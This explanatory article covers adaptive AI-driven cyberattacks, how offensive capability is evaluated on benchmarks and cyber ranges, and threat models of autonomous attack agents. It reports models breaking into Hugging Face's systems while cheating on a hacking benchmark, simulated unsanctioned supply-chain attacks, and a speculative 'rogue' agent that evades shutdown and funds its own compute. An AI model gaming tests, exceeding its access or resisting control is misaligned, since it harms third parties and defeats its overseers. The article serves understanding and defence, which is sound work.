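# Adaptive AI-driven cyberattacks and why their dangerous capabilities are hard to characterise in advance

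## What is an adaptive AI-driven cyberattack?

An adaptive AI-driven cyberattack is an attack on a computer system in which an AI system chooses each step based on what it has observed so far, instead of following a fixed script. A cyberattack is any malicious attempt to get into a computer, network or device, usually to steal information, destroy it or hold it to ransom. Attackers have used software for the repetitive parts of this work for decades. AI models can now also make some of the decisions, such as where to look, what to try and what to do when an attempt fails.

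That makes the attacks harder to predict. A conventional attack program does what its author wrote, and a defender who has a copy can take it apart to see what it will do. Much of what an AI system does depends on the model, the software around it, the money its operator spends and the network it encounters.

### The stages of an intrusion

Break-ins follow a rough order, which defenders often draw as a chain. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven links: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses this chain together with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of real intruders' actions sorted by purpose (such as "initial access", "lateral movement" and "exfiltration"). Five simpler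 steps are enough to follow most accounts of an attack.

Suppose a criminal group wants the customer records of a mid-sized insurer. It starts by finding a target and learning which of its machines face the internet, what software they run, and who works there. Then it gets in, perhaps by tricking an employee out of a password or exploiting a flaw in one of those machines. This first point of access is usually of little value, such as a clerk's account or a web server with no important data on it. So the group tries to gain administrator privileges, which would let it open other people's files and change settings. With those privileges, it moves from machine to machine until it reaches the records, then either copies them out or encrypts them and demands payment. Real intrusions are less orderly. An intruder who reaches a new machine has to look around again, this time from inside the network.

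Several of these steps can depend on a *vulnerability*, a flaw in a system that an attacker can use. An *exploit* is the code that uses it. Many vulnerabilities are publicly known, and the maker has already issued a fix that the victim has not installed. A *zero-day* is worse because the maker does not know about it and has had zero days to fix it. According to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, an exploit for a zero-day in a web browser can cost between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars.

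Finding a zero-day can take specialists months, and expensive stages like this have limited sophisticated attacks to groups with money and skill. Rodriguez and colleagues build their argument on this point. The main danger they see is that AI could make such a stage far less expensive, so they look for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers get stuck. This is a sensible way to read any news about AI and hacking, because a model that writes excellent exploits changes little for a gang that struggles mainly to stay unnoticed once inside.

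### Automation, assistance and autonomy

In November 1988 a program now known as the Morris worm copied itself across the early internet and infected thousands of computers within a day, about a tenth of those connected. Its programmer had fixed its methods before releasing it, and it spread without anyone steering it and without evaluating its options. This is *automation*, in which software carries out predefined steps without help. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, compares automation to a factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times.

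In *AI assistance*, a person runs the attack and asks a model for help with parts of it, such as writing a convincing email, writing code or explaining an error message. The person still decides whether the model's answer is good and carries out the next step.

*Autonomy* means that the machine, rather than a person, makes the decisions. Mayoral-Vilches contrasts a traditional web scanner, which crawls a site and flags whatever matches a list of known problems, with an AI agent, which picks the parts of the site that look promising, writes an exploit for them, runs it and interprets the results.

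Most real cases fall somewhere between assistance and full autonomy, and claims of autonomy are easy to exaggerate. Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist at the security firm Alias Robotics, proposed six levels, from no tools at all to a system that handles every security task in all conditions without human involvement. In June 2025 he found nothing at the top level. He criticised the marketing of XBOW, an AI system that attacks software with permission in order to find flaws. Its maker had advertised it as fully autonomous, but staff reviewed its findings before submitting them. His criticism is fair, though his own team builds a rival product. It is less informative about attackers, because the staff review was done to satisfy a bug-reporting platform's policy on automated tools, which wouldn't constrain a criminal.

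*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, has a more useful rule, which is to classify real events by the authority the system exercised at the time rather than the most autonomy the product allows. The registry counts a coding agent from the company Replit as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a task that a user had given it. It counts a posting bot called Remoteli as fully autonomous because it chose and published text in a continuous loop with no human check. Remoteli's job was just to post text on the internet, so full autonomy does not imply great skill. By the same rule, the AI-run espionage campaign of 2025 was semi-autonomous, since people stepped in only at critical decisions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also class it this way in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

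Computer systems were attacking and defending software without human help well before language models could. On 4 August 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which autonomous systems competed for eleven hours to find flaws in software, prove them with working exploits and repair them. The winner then played against human teams in the contest at the DEF CON hacker convention. The systems' autonomy was narrow, because the organisers had standardised how they proved flaws and scored points. They did not have to handle open-ended tasks such as reading a company's email to work out where its payroll was.

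### Where adaptivity comes in

*A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) separates automation from autonomy by adaptive behaviour, independent problem-solving and the amount of human intervention. These often occur together, but for attacks it is useful to consider adaptivity separately. An attack is adaptive if its next step depends on what the last one revealed, whereas autonomy concerns who may act. A worm that tries three built-in break-in methods in turn is unsupervised, but it does not adapt, because its author fixed the list in advance. An agent that must ask its operator before every command can still adapt, because it works out what to propose from earlier results.

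Suppose an agent has to reach a payroll database on a test network, starting from one ordinary user's account. It first tries the obvious route, a known flaw in the server in front of the database, but the server's reply shows that the owner has already installed the fix. A simple script would stop or try the same attack again. The agent instead searches the files its account can open, without being told to, and finds a password that opens the database.

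As recently as February 2026, AI agents were bad at adapting. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes trials on capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking exercises solved by finding a hidden string. The agents tended to succeed at the first try or not at all, and after an error they failed to debug their work or switch to another plan. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the same month that agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation, and failed to recover from simple mistakes without human help.

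That description is out of date for the best models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks on which a whole attack can play out. Some of the harder ones, which AISI built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), have proper defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models compromised the hardest of these ranges in every run they completed. The designers had planted no route through it for a prepared script to follow, so the models had to find paths that nobody had intended.

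An AI-driven attack can also adapt after the break-in. Criminals have favoured ransomware partly because locking files and demanding money works on almost any victim, whereas working out what would hurt each victim most, or sell best, took too much skilled labour. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents could change this because they can read through a victim's documents, images and recordings cheaply and tailor the attack to what they find. They can also change methods when they run into a security measure, and operate through the same menus and functions as a legitimate user. Defenders who watch for strange programs may struggle to detect this last approach, since it may not involve any.

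### Model, scaffold and safeguards

A model by itself only turns an input into an output, though news reports tend to credit "the model" with an attack. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It issues a command, receives the result, and uses that result to choose the next command. The *scaffold* is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, and it can greatly affect how well the agent performs. For example, if a model loses track of which machines it has already tried, a scaffold that keeps a record may fix the problem without any change to the model.

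*Safeguards* are measures that keep users away from an ability the model has. They include training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts and limiting who gets access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round safeguards, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applies a stricter limit to accounts it rates as higher risk and refuses them a broader range of topics, so two customers can put the same question to the same model and get different answers. In the Zero Energy runs, AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so its results describe what the models can do, which is more than an ordinary customer could expect from them.

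The developer of an *open-weight model* has much less control over how it is used. Anyone can download the parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model), run the model on their own machines and alter it, including by training away its refusals. They don't need an account, so no company monitors their use.

### Capability, propensity and risk

How capable a model appears to be at hacking depends on the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous abilities, reports several different results for one model. On a suite that involves finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. On a suite of full attack scenarios, which require planning and recovery from failure, it averaged 59%. On short, well-defined tasks,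 it solved 20 out of 22 at least once, which is a lenient way to count. Someone could quote any of these figures as the model's hacking ability. The model also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels may be a poor guide to what is difficult for it.

Other systems have been just as uneven. Bengio and colleagues mention one that placed in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level capture-the-flag contest, but solved nothing in the professional-level PlaidCTF. They also warn that success when a program's source code is available does not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see. Their glossary defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". These conditions include the scaffold, the *inference compute* (the computing power a model uses while it works on a task) and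 the quality of the *elicitation* (testers' efforts to get the model's best performance). A system's capabilities are therefore best described by a *capability profile*, which sets out what it can do across tasks, targets, budgets and conditions.

*Propensity* is what a system tends to do with the abilities it has. Bengio and colleagues distinguish it from capability when they discuss loss of human control over AI, and the distinction also applies to cyberattacks. In September 2026, AISI published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software or a supplier that the victim relies on, and "unsanctioned" means that nobody had authorised it. The evaluation used simulations, so it provides evidence of the model's propensity but doesn't show how often this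 would happen in ordinary use. A model can also refuse work that it could easily do. Propensity matters most when the operator means no harm. A criminal will ask for the attack outright, so the risk then depends on whether the model can do it and whether the safeguards hold.

*Risk* is the combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. No test of a model alone can measure it, because it depends on both the attacker and the target. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) sorts attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists (who act for a political cause), thrill seekers and insiders. A state with large expert teams might use a capable model mostly to work faster and on more targets at once, whereas a thrill seeker could gain abilities they never had. An insider may need little technical help because they already have access. As for targets,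 Lohn points out that a major bank can pay skilled people to watch its systems around the clock and a small firm cannot, so an agent that the bank would catch might go unnoticed at the firm.

The UK government made the same distinction when it published AISI's first report on trends in advanced AI. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the findings show what systems can do in controlled tests and are not an assessment of real-world risk. Even a defender who takes a score at face value may not know what it means in practice. Rodriguez and colleagues ask what an organisation should do on learning that a model is good at reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. The organisation might buy different protection, rewrite its emergency plans, or conclude that the danger is confined to some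 niche, but it cannot tell from the score which of these is right.

More capable AI can lower risk if a system's owner uses it before an attacker does. In 2026, AISI spent two weeks running a range of frontier models against a staging copy of its own research platform to look for errors in how staff had set up the cloud systems. The models helped AISI's engineers find several real problems, which the engineers then fixed.

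## How could AI systems come to attack adaptively?

One of the problems the models found in AISI's research platform took five steps to exploit. An ordinary user who completed all five could reach other users' work and data without those users having to do anything. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, the small units of text that companies bill for when a model is used.

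General improvements in a model and training aimed at hacking can each make it able to attack adaptively. An operator can increase this ability through the software around the model and by running many copies at once.

### Hacking skill as a by-product

A programmer fixing a bug and an intruder exploiting it do mostly the same work. Both read unfamiliar code, guess how it will handle odd input, write something to test the guess and interpret the resulting error. According to the by-product argument, a model that gets better at programming will therefore get better at breaking into systems, whether or not its developer wants that.

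AISI made this argument after testing GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI regards the attack skills it first saw in Claude Mythos Preview as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. (Mythos Preview is a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations, because of its hacking ability.)

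Earlier models were bad at hacking for the same reasons that they were bad at programming. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes models from eighteen months before it as struggling with basic logic and having limited coding ability and reasoning depth. They routinely failed at groundwork such as checking a simple compiled program for memory errors.

AI hacking and software engineering abilities have also grown at nearly the same pace. A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the time horizon for hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For software engineering, results from METR, a non-profit that measures AI autonomy, imply a doubling every 4.2 months. The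 similar growth rates may well have a common cause, but they could also have arisen because developers were training models for both abilities at once.

A leap in hacking without a matching leap in programming would count against the argument, and something like that may have happened in 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored well above AISI's trend for hacking, but adding Mythos Preview to the software figures shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports a similar break in Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability, with Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol far above the earlier trend. The size of the leap on AISI's tasks is hard to measure because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks and the suite had no harder ones.

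### Training for the attack itself

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests another explanation for the leap, that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks. The essay is openly speculative and draws on no inside information. Anthropic has given a different account, but the essay's reasoning about the method is still worth following.

The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Hacking suits this method unusually well because checking whether a break-in worked is far easier than carrying one out, open-source software provides an almost endless supply of practice targets, and AI companies already have sealed-off test environments from training models to write code. The essay suggests that companies could also convert the environments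 they built for safety testing into training material. It also points to Mythos's published results, which show huge gains in hacking, substantial gains in software engineering and smaller gains in most other areas.

However, this kind of training works only if the model can already break in occasionally, because without any successes there is nothing to strengthen. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* supposes that Mythos's coding skill got it that far. General skill could therefore have produced the first successes and direct training the leap that followed, so the two explanations are compatible.

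It matters which of these contributes more. If hacking skill is mostly a by-product, a company can't keep it out of a model by leaving hacking out of the training, and every good coding agent will have some of it. If the skill comes mostly from direct training, a careful developer can leave that training out, but an attacker can add it to an open-weight model. The essay predicted that existing open-weight models would reach roughly Mythos's level within a year if someone trained them this way. A developer could settle much of the question by training two copies of one model, one with hacking exercises and one without, and publishing the difference in their hacking skill.

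Governments may have training material that companies lack. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, relays a warning about Chinese cyber ranges, where people practise attacks on critical infrastructure. Records of those exercises could teach a model which attack routes work and where attackers get stuck, but the warning isn't evidence that anyone has used them this way.

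### Observing, planning, acting and recovering

A model needs the agent's loop to use its skill adaptively, however it acquired that skill. An agent that controls a clerk's computer at an insurance company, for example, might run a command and get back several thousand lines of output, of which perhaps three matter. It has to find those lines and choose which to follow up.

If a step fails, the agent has to work out why. It may have mistyped the command, in which case it should correct it and run it again. A security product may have blocked the attempt, in which case it should try a variation. Or the machine may not have the flaw, in which case it should drop the idea. An agent that confuses these cases will abandon routes that could have worked or keep attacking a flaw that isn't there.

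Any part of the loop can be the weak point. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six AI systems on real web applications and on simulated company networks. When the researchers gave more concrete hints about where the weaknesses were, the best system's success rate on the web tasks roughly doubled, so much of the difficulty had been in finding where to attack. Even with those hints, it failed at about two thirds of the web tasks.

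Planning matters most when no single flaw is enough for an attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into *primitives* and combine these into complete attacks. A primitive is one small thing that a flaw lets an attacker do, such as read a piece of memory that should be off limits, and it may be nearly harmless on its own.

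The main weakness of earlier models was that they recovered poorly from setbacks. Many soon got stuck, and AISI found that giving them a bigger budget mostly added cost rather than progress. The systems that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026 could alter their attack code when a machine's defences blocked it. But their results varied between runs of the same task, their longer attack chains broke down, and they set off *honeypots*, decoy machines that exist to expose intruders.

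### The arithmetic of a chain

Better recovery can affect the outcome far more than one would guess. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* uses a simulated corporate network where a full attack takes 32 steps and requires a variety of skills. The success rates below are invented, but 32 steps is a realistic length for an attack.

Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attack. The chance of completing all 32 is

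0.95³² ≈ 0.19, or 19%.

Now let the agent retry each failed step once, again with a 95% chance. A step fails only if both tries fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The chance of completing the attack becomes

0.9975³² ≈ 0.92, or 92%.

With a 5% chance of failing at each step, an agent that attempted all 32 steps would fail at 1.6 of them on average. An agent that recovers from a share *r* of its failed steps completes the attack with probability (0.95 + 0.05*r*)³². This is about 19% for an agent that never recovers and 72% for one that recovers from 80% of its failures.

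| Failed steps the agent recovers from | Success at each step | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 19% |
| 20% | 96% | 27% |
| 40% | 97% | 38% |
| 60% | 98% | 52% |
| 80% | 99% | 72% |
| 95% (one independent retry) | 99.75% | 92% |

Someone who tested the steps one at a time would see an improvement of less than five percentage points from the top row to the bottom, and might reasonably call it minor. Being able to retry a failed step can also matter more than getting it right the first time. An agent that gets only 90% of steps right but can retry each one completes the attack 72% of the time, far more often than the agent that gets 95% right but can't retry.

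The weak point is the assumption that a retry is independent of the first try. An agent that fails because it doesn't know how to do something will usually fail again. IAPS notes that earlier models repeated approaches that had already failed, and such retries don't help. If a retry can't fix half of all failures and works 95% of the time on the rest, the attack succeeds 43% of the time, less than half the rate with independent retries.

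Some steps of an attack are also harder than others. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of an attack and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A single hard step can greatly reduce the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If 31 steps each have a 99% chance of success and one has a 20% chance, the attack succeeds 15% of the time, and allowing one retry at every step raises that only to 36%.

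On a live network, a failure can also make the next attempt harder. A few wrong passwords may lock an account, and a blocked program may lead someone to inspect the machine. The 32-step range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent could retry there with little downside except the extra computing.

Some departures from the assumption favour the attacker. The agent may learn from a failed attempt which defence it faces, and so do better on its second try. Real networks also tend to have more than one way through, so failing at one step doesn't have to end the attack.

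### Parallel attempts, memory and teams

An operator can also repeat the whole attack. If one run has a 19% chance of success, ten independent runs have an 88% chance of at least one success. A criminal who doesn't mind which company pays can aim each run at a different company. This can work even if most runs fail, as long as each one costs little. But runs of the same model aren't fully independent, because they share the same blind spots and may all get stuck in the same place.

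Shared memory helps AI agents adapt during an attack. If copies of an agent keep a common record of what they have tried, one copy can skip a route that failed for another, and all of them can use a password that any one of them finds.

A scaffold can also divide the work among several agents. One agent keeps the overall plan while others map the network, study a piece of software or sort through stolen files. This suits tasks whose parts need little shared information, such as reconnaissance or searching for flaws. It helps much less with work that has to happen in order, such as gaining higher privileges on one machine or winning one employee's trust. Two agents in the same network can also interfere with each other or set off an alarm that exposes both.

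Tools and coordinating software can make up for a weaker model. IAPS reports that smaller models dating back to late 2024 have completed some cyber ranges when researchers gave them tools and an orchestration layer, which is software that coordinates the agents and their tasks. Its report therefore treats a model's results when tested by itself as a lower bound on what it can do. That seems right for a capable attacker, but a less capable one may lack such software or build it badly.

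### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

If these developments go far enough, an agent will be able to run an entire campaign alone. IAPS calls such agents *highly autonomous cyber-capable agents* (HACCAs) and thinks they could emerge by the end of the decade if current trends continue.

To meet the full definition, a HACCA must attack well-defended networks in many stages, over weeks or longer, without human supervision, and it must be able to keep its own operation going. The minimum standard is what ten experienced hackers could achieve in several months with up to $1 million, about the level of a major ransomware gang. The AI-run espionage campaign of 2025 does not meet the definition because people still made the critical decisions.

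To keep the operation going, the agent has to maintain the computers it runs on, coordinate its copies, obtain computing power and money, avoid detection and shutdown, and adapt or improve itself. An agent acting alone has to do all of this, but one working for a government or a gang can leave several of these tasks to its operators.

The functions are at very different stages:

- **Infrastructure** is a burden. The first suitable models would probably need tens to hundreds of high-end AI chips. The files of a large model run to hundreds of gigabytes, whereas the program that installed the WannaCry ransomware in 2017 was under four megabytes. A HACCA could hardly hide a large model on an office computer, so it would have to direct the attack from elsewhere, and that produces traffic which defenders can look for.
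- **Coordination** exists in part, in the orchestration software that already runs teams of agents.
- **Resources** are partly within reach. Agents can already pay for computing with digital currency, but in 2025 tests they failed the identity checks that ordinary cloud providers use.
- **Evasion** exists in small pieces. Changing attack code to get past one defence is a long way from staying hidden for months on a network that people are watching.
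- **Improvement** is possible up to a point. An agent can write itself new tools or rework its scaffold, but training a better successor from scratch would cost roughly $100 million to $1 billion.

AI systems' attack skills have improved faster than the HACCA forecast assumed. The forecast estimated when AI would be able to complete, half the time, tasks that take a human expert a month. The trend for software tasks gave a date of late 2028, and the trend for hacking tasks, with task length doubling every eight months, gave the second quarter of 2030. AISI has since lowered that doubling time to 4.7 months, which would bring the second date forward to about spring 2028. A complete HACCA could come later than either date, because it needs other abilities that may develop more slowly. An agent that succeeds half the time on long test tasks may also still be too unreliable for steps that it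 can attempt only once.

The most alarming case is a "rogue" HACCA, which is no longer under anyone's control. Its operators might lose control if it pursues their goal in a way they didn't intend, an enemy hijacks it, or several agents interact in unforeseen ways. If it could then earn or steal enough money to pay for its computing, and replace its copies as fast as authorities shut them down, it would become an independent attacker. There would be nobody to arrest, and the threat of retaliation, which restrains states, might not deter it.

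There are good reasons to doubt this, and proponents of the idea accept many of them. Early HACCAs might fail to cover their costs and run out of computing power. A rogue agent's aims could drift until it no longer pursued anything in particular. Its makers might have built in a way to switch it off. It would probably need human help to get hardware, and the people helping it could steal from it or report it. Even if a population of rogue agents survived, it might remain a nuisance that police and companies keep in check, much as they do with cybercriminals now.

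Some of these obstacles are likely to weaken. Models that run on a single consumer graphics card have tended to match the best models of six to twelve months earlier, so the need for a large cluster may not last. An agent built on an open-weight model could download its parameters again instead of moving them from machine to machine. The need to earn money, pass identity checks and avoid attention for months seems likely to last longer, because it depends on institutions and people as well as on the model. A HACCA that a state or a gang directs and pays for is therefore a much nearer prospect than one that sustains itself.

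A capable model can attack an outside company on its own initiative, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. According to Epoch AI, the models autonomously exploited at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. But they were trying to get a better benchmark result, which doesn't require an agent to support itself or survive a shutdown.

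## How is offensive capability tested, and what have the tests found?

The benchmark that OpenAI's models tried to cheat on in July 2026 is one of many tests of how well an AI system can carry out cyberattacks. Researchers call these tests dangerous-capability evaluations. The approach took shape in 2023, when Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and co-authors from several AI companies and universities published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They argued that developers should test models directly for abilities that could do great harm, with offensive hacking as a leading example, and should separately test whether models tend to use such abilities harmfully.

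Testers can seldom let a model try to break into a real company, so they use substitutes, each of which keeps only some of the difficulty of a real attack. Most recent results come from models working alone. Rodriguez and colleagues also list benchmarks that test a model's knowledge of security, and *uplift studies*, which measure how much better people do at a task with AI help.

### Exercises and known flaws

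Capture-the-flag tasks are the simplest of these tests. Grading is easy and unambiguous, because a model can't produce the hidden string without solving the task. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% and the older GPT-5.4 52.4%.

A pass shows that the model has a particular skill and can use it when directed to the right target. The exercise itself implies that a flaw exists and that somebody has solved it before, which an intruder facing a company's website can't assume. Liu and colleagues point out that many benchmarks also start from a service known to be vulnerable, so the model doesn't have to find one. A typical exercise also doesn't penalise noise, so a model can try a thousand guesses that would have set off alarms elsewhere.

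Exploit-writing benchmarks use real software instead of puzzles. According to the security company MindFort, ExploitBench consists of 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, spread over 13 public releases of Chrome. To pass, the agent must get a real copy of the browser to run code of the agent's choosing. This is much harder than making the browser crash, which is often enough to show that a flaw exists.

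GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. When OpenAI then used a version of the benchmark rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, the score fell to 39.0%, according to *GPT-6 Astra* by the Italian company noze. The model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a benchmark of the same type.

There are two likely reasons for the drop from 100% to 39%. Once a vendor has fixed a flaw, researchers often publish explanations of it and sometimes working exploits, and the model may have learned from these in training. The newer flaws may also be harder. The two scores don't show how much each reason contributed. The 39% is more relevant to a company that updates its browsers within days. A company still running last year's version has the kind of flaws on which the model scored 100%, and is no safer if the model had partly memorised how to exploit them.

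### Searching for unknown flaws

Memorisation is much less of a problem if nobody knows the answer. In a search for zero-days, testers give the model current software or a device, and an objective such as running a command on it or reading data that should be off limits. A success can be very convincing evidence of capability, because the flaw is real and was previously unknown.

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted vulnerability or prepared route to a solution. Some require the model to discover a new flaw, while others can be solved with a known flaw in a realistic setup. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. At the same price per token, GPT-6 Astra's successful runs would also have been substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

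The new flaws that GPT-6 Astra found show how much the value of a zero-day can vary:

- In a widely used open-source database, the model found a memory error and wrote an exploit that ran code with the privileges of the database program. An attacker who could reach such a server over the network could use this to run commands and read whatever the database program can read. The flaw was present in several lines of releases, including the latest.
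- In the JavaScript engine of a common browser, it found another memory error and again managed to run its own code. But Irregular had turned off the browser's *sandbox*, a barrier that confines a web page's code. Against an ordinary user the attacker would need a second flaw to get past it.
- On an up-to-date mobile device, it found that an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them.

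These two vulnerabilities would each add one to a count of zero-days, although the first could give an attacker a company's data and the second provides only half of what an attack needs.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A capture-the-flag task always has a solution, so a model that fails has missed it, but a current phone may have no flaw that anyone could have found in the time. Irregular's difficulty labels, already a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra's results, are no better for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium and 17% of the hard. Only the top grade, "Elite", was clearly harder than the rest, since neither model solved any of its challenges.

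Zero-days also turn up in tests that weren't designed to find them. One of the systems that Liu and colleagues tested found an unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program, that would let an attacker write files anywhere. The system earned no points for it because the flaw wasn't on the researchers' list.

### Which stages does AI make cheaper?

A defender can't learn from any of these scores how much easier an attack has become. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to measure this by treating the cost of an attack roughly as economists treat the cost of living. Just as a price index follows a basket of goods that a typical household buys, their measure follows a basket of typical attacks, which they update as attackers change their habits.

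Researchers started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, collected by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, and picked out seven representative types of attack. To find the bottlenecks in each type, they assessed how much time, labour and specialist knowledge each stage requires of human attackers, and how hard it is to repeat on many victims. They then wrote tests for the stages where AI could change these factors most, so that defenders could see where to spend money.

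An invented example shows why this can give a different answer from a list of scores. Suppose an attack takes a skilled team 100 working days: 60 to find a usable flaw, 30 to stay hidden inside the network, and 10 for everything else, including the phishing emails. An AI system that does all the work in the last category saves 10 days. One that cuts the search for a flaw from 60 days to 6 saves 54, leaving 46. Staying hidden would then account for about two thirds of the remaining work. Even a model that found flaws instantly could save only another 6 days, so testers should turn their attention to hiding.

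Days of work are an incomplete measure, as the knowledge category reflects. A gang with nobody who can find flaws can't complete that 60-day stage at all unless it buys the result. If a model takes over the stage, the gang can attempt a type of attack that it couldn't before.

The benchmark has 50 new challenges, none based on public exercises that models might have seen in training. It covers some stages of an attack that other tests had neglected, such as gathering intelligence on a target and keeping an operation secret. The first result, now outdated, was for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of the 50: both trivial ones, 6 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once over many tries, and only 16% of its 1,270 individual attempts succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded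 that models of the time offered attackers more speed and scale but no breakthrough.

They found that other evaluations concentrated on finding and exploiting flaws, and paid too little attention to avoiding detection and keeping access after a break-in. That criticism has stayed relevant longer than the score, because several of the best-known results since then come from evaluations with the same gap.

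Prices for the most studied stage have fallen fast. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a trial in which the company had seven generally available models look for one critical zero-day in V8 that wasn't in their training data. None of the models available in May could find it. In July one found it for $43, and in September one did so for $4. Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws and chose this single flaw itself, so the exact rate of decline means little. Still, this is the kind of measurement the DeepMind method calls for, since it tracks the price of one costly stage over time on a fixed task. The trial didn't measure the price of the other stages.

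### Whole attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range tests whether a model can link the stages of an attack. Testers can score how far the model gets or whether it reaches the final goal.

AISI's The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network used in the earlier calculation, simulates a small, weakly defended company. Its designers deliberately left a route through it. The Decoder reports that AISI estimates human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps per run, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

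The size of the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 depends on whether we count steps or full takeovers. Mythos Preview completed about 40% more steps, but it achieved three takeovers while Opus 4.6 achieved none, which makes the gap look like a difference in kind. Step counts are better for tracking gradual progress. Takeovers matter more to a victim, though an intruder who stops at step 22 may already have done serious damage.

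*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later *checkpoint* of Mythos Preview (a version saved at another point in its training) completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. That checkpoint was also the first to solve Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. Control systems run physical equipment such as pumps and valves, so an attack on one can do damage that restoring files from a backup won't repair.

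Ten runs are too few for fine comparisons. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, nine successes in twenty runs would still split at least as unevenly as six and three about 37% of the time. Reports differ on whether GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs (gentic.news) or 3 (*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*), but with so few runs the difference doesn't matter for most purposes. The success at Cooling Tower is better evidence that the later checkpoint had improved, because no earlier model had solved that range.

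A more serious limitation is that The Last Ones was deliberately built with a route for breaking in. A model that completes it has found and followed that route, so the result gives little idea of what the model would do in a network whose owner had tried to close every route.

### Zero Energy

AISI built its next major range, Zero Energy, to test whether a model could find and exploit a path through a company network that nobody had deliberately made vulnerable (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

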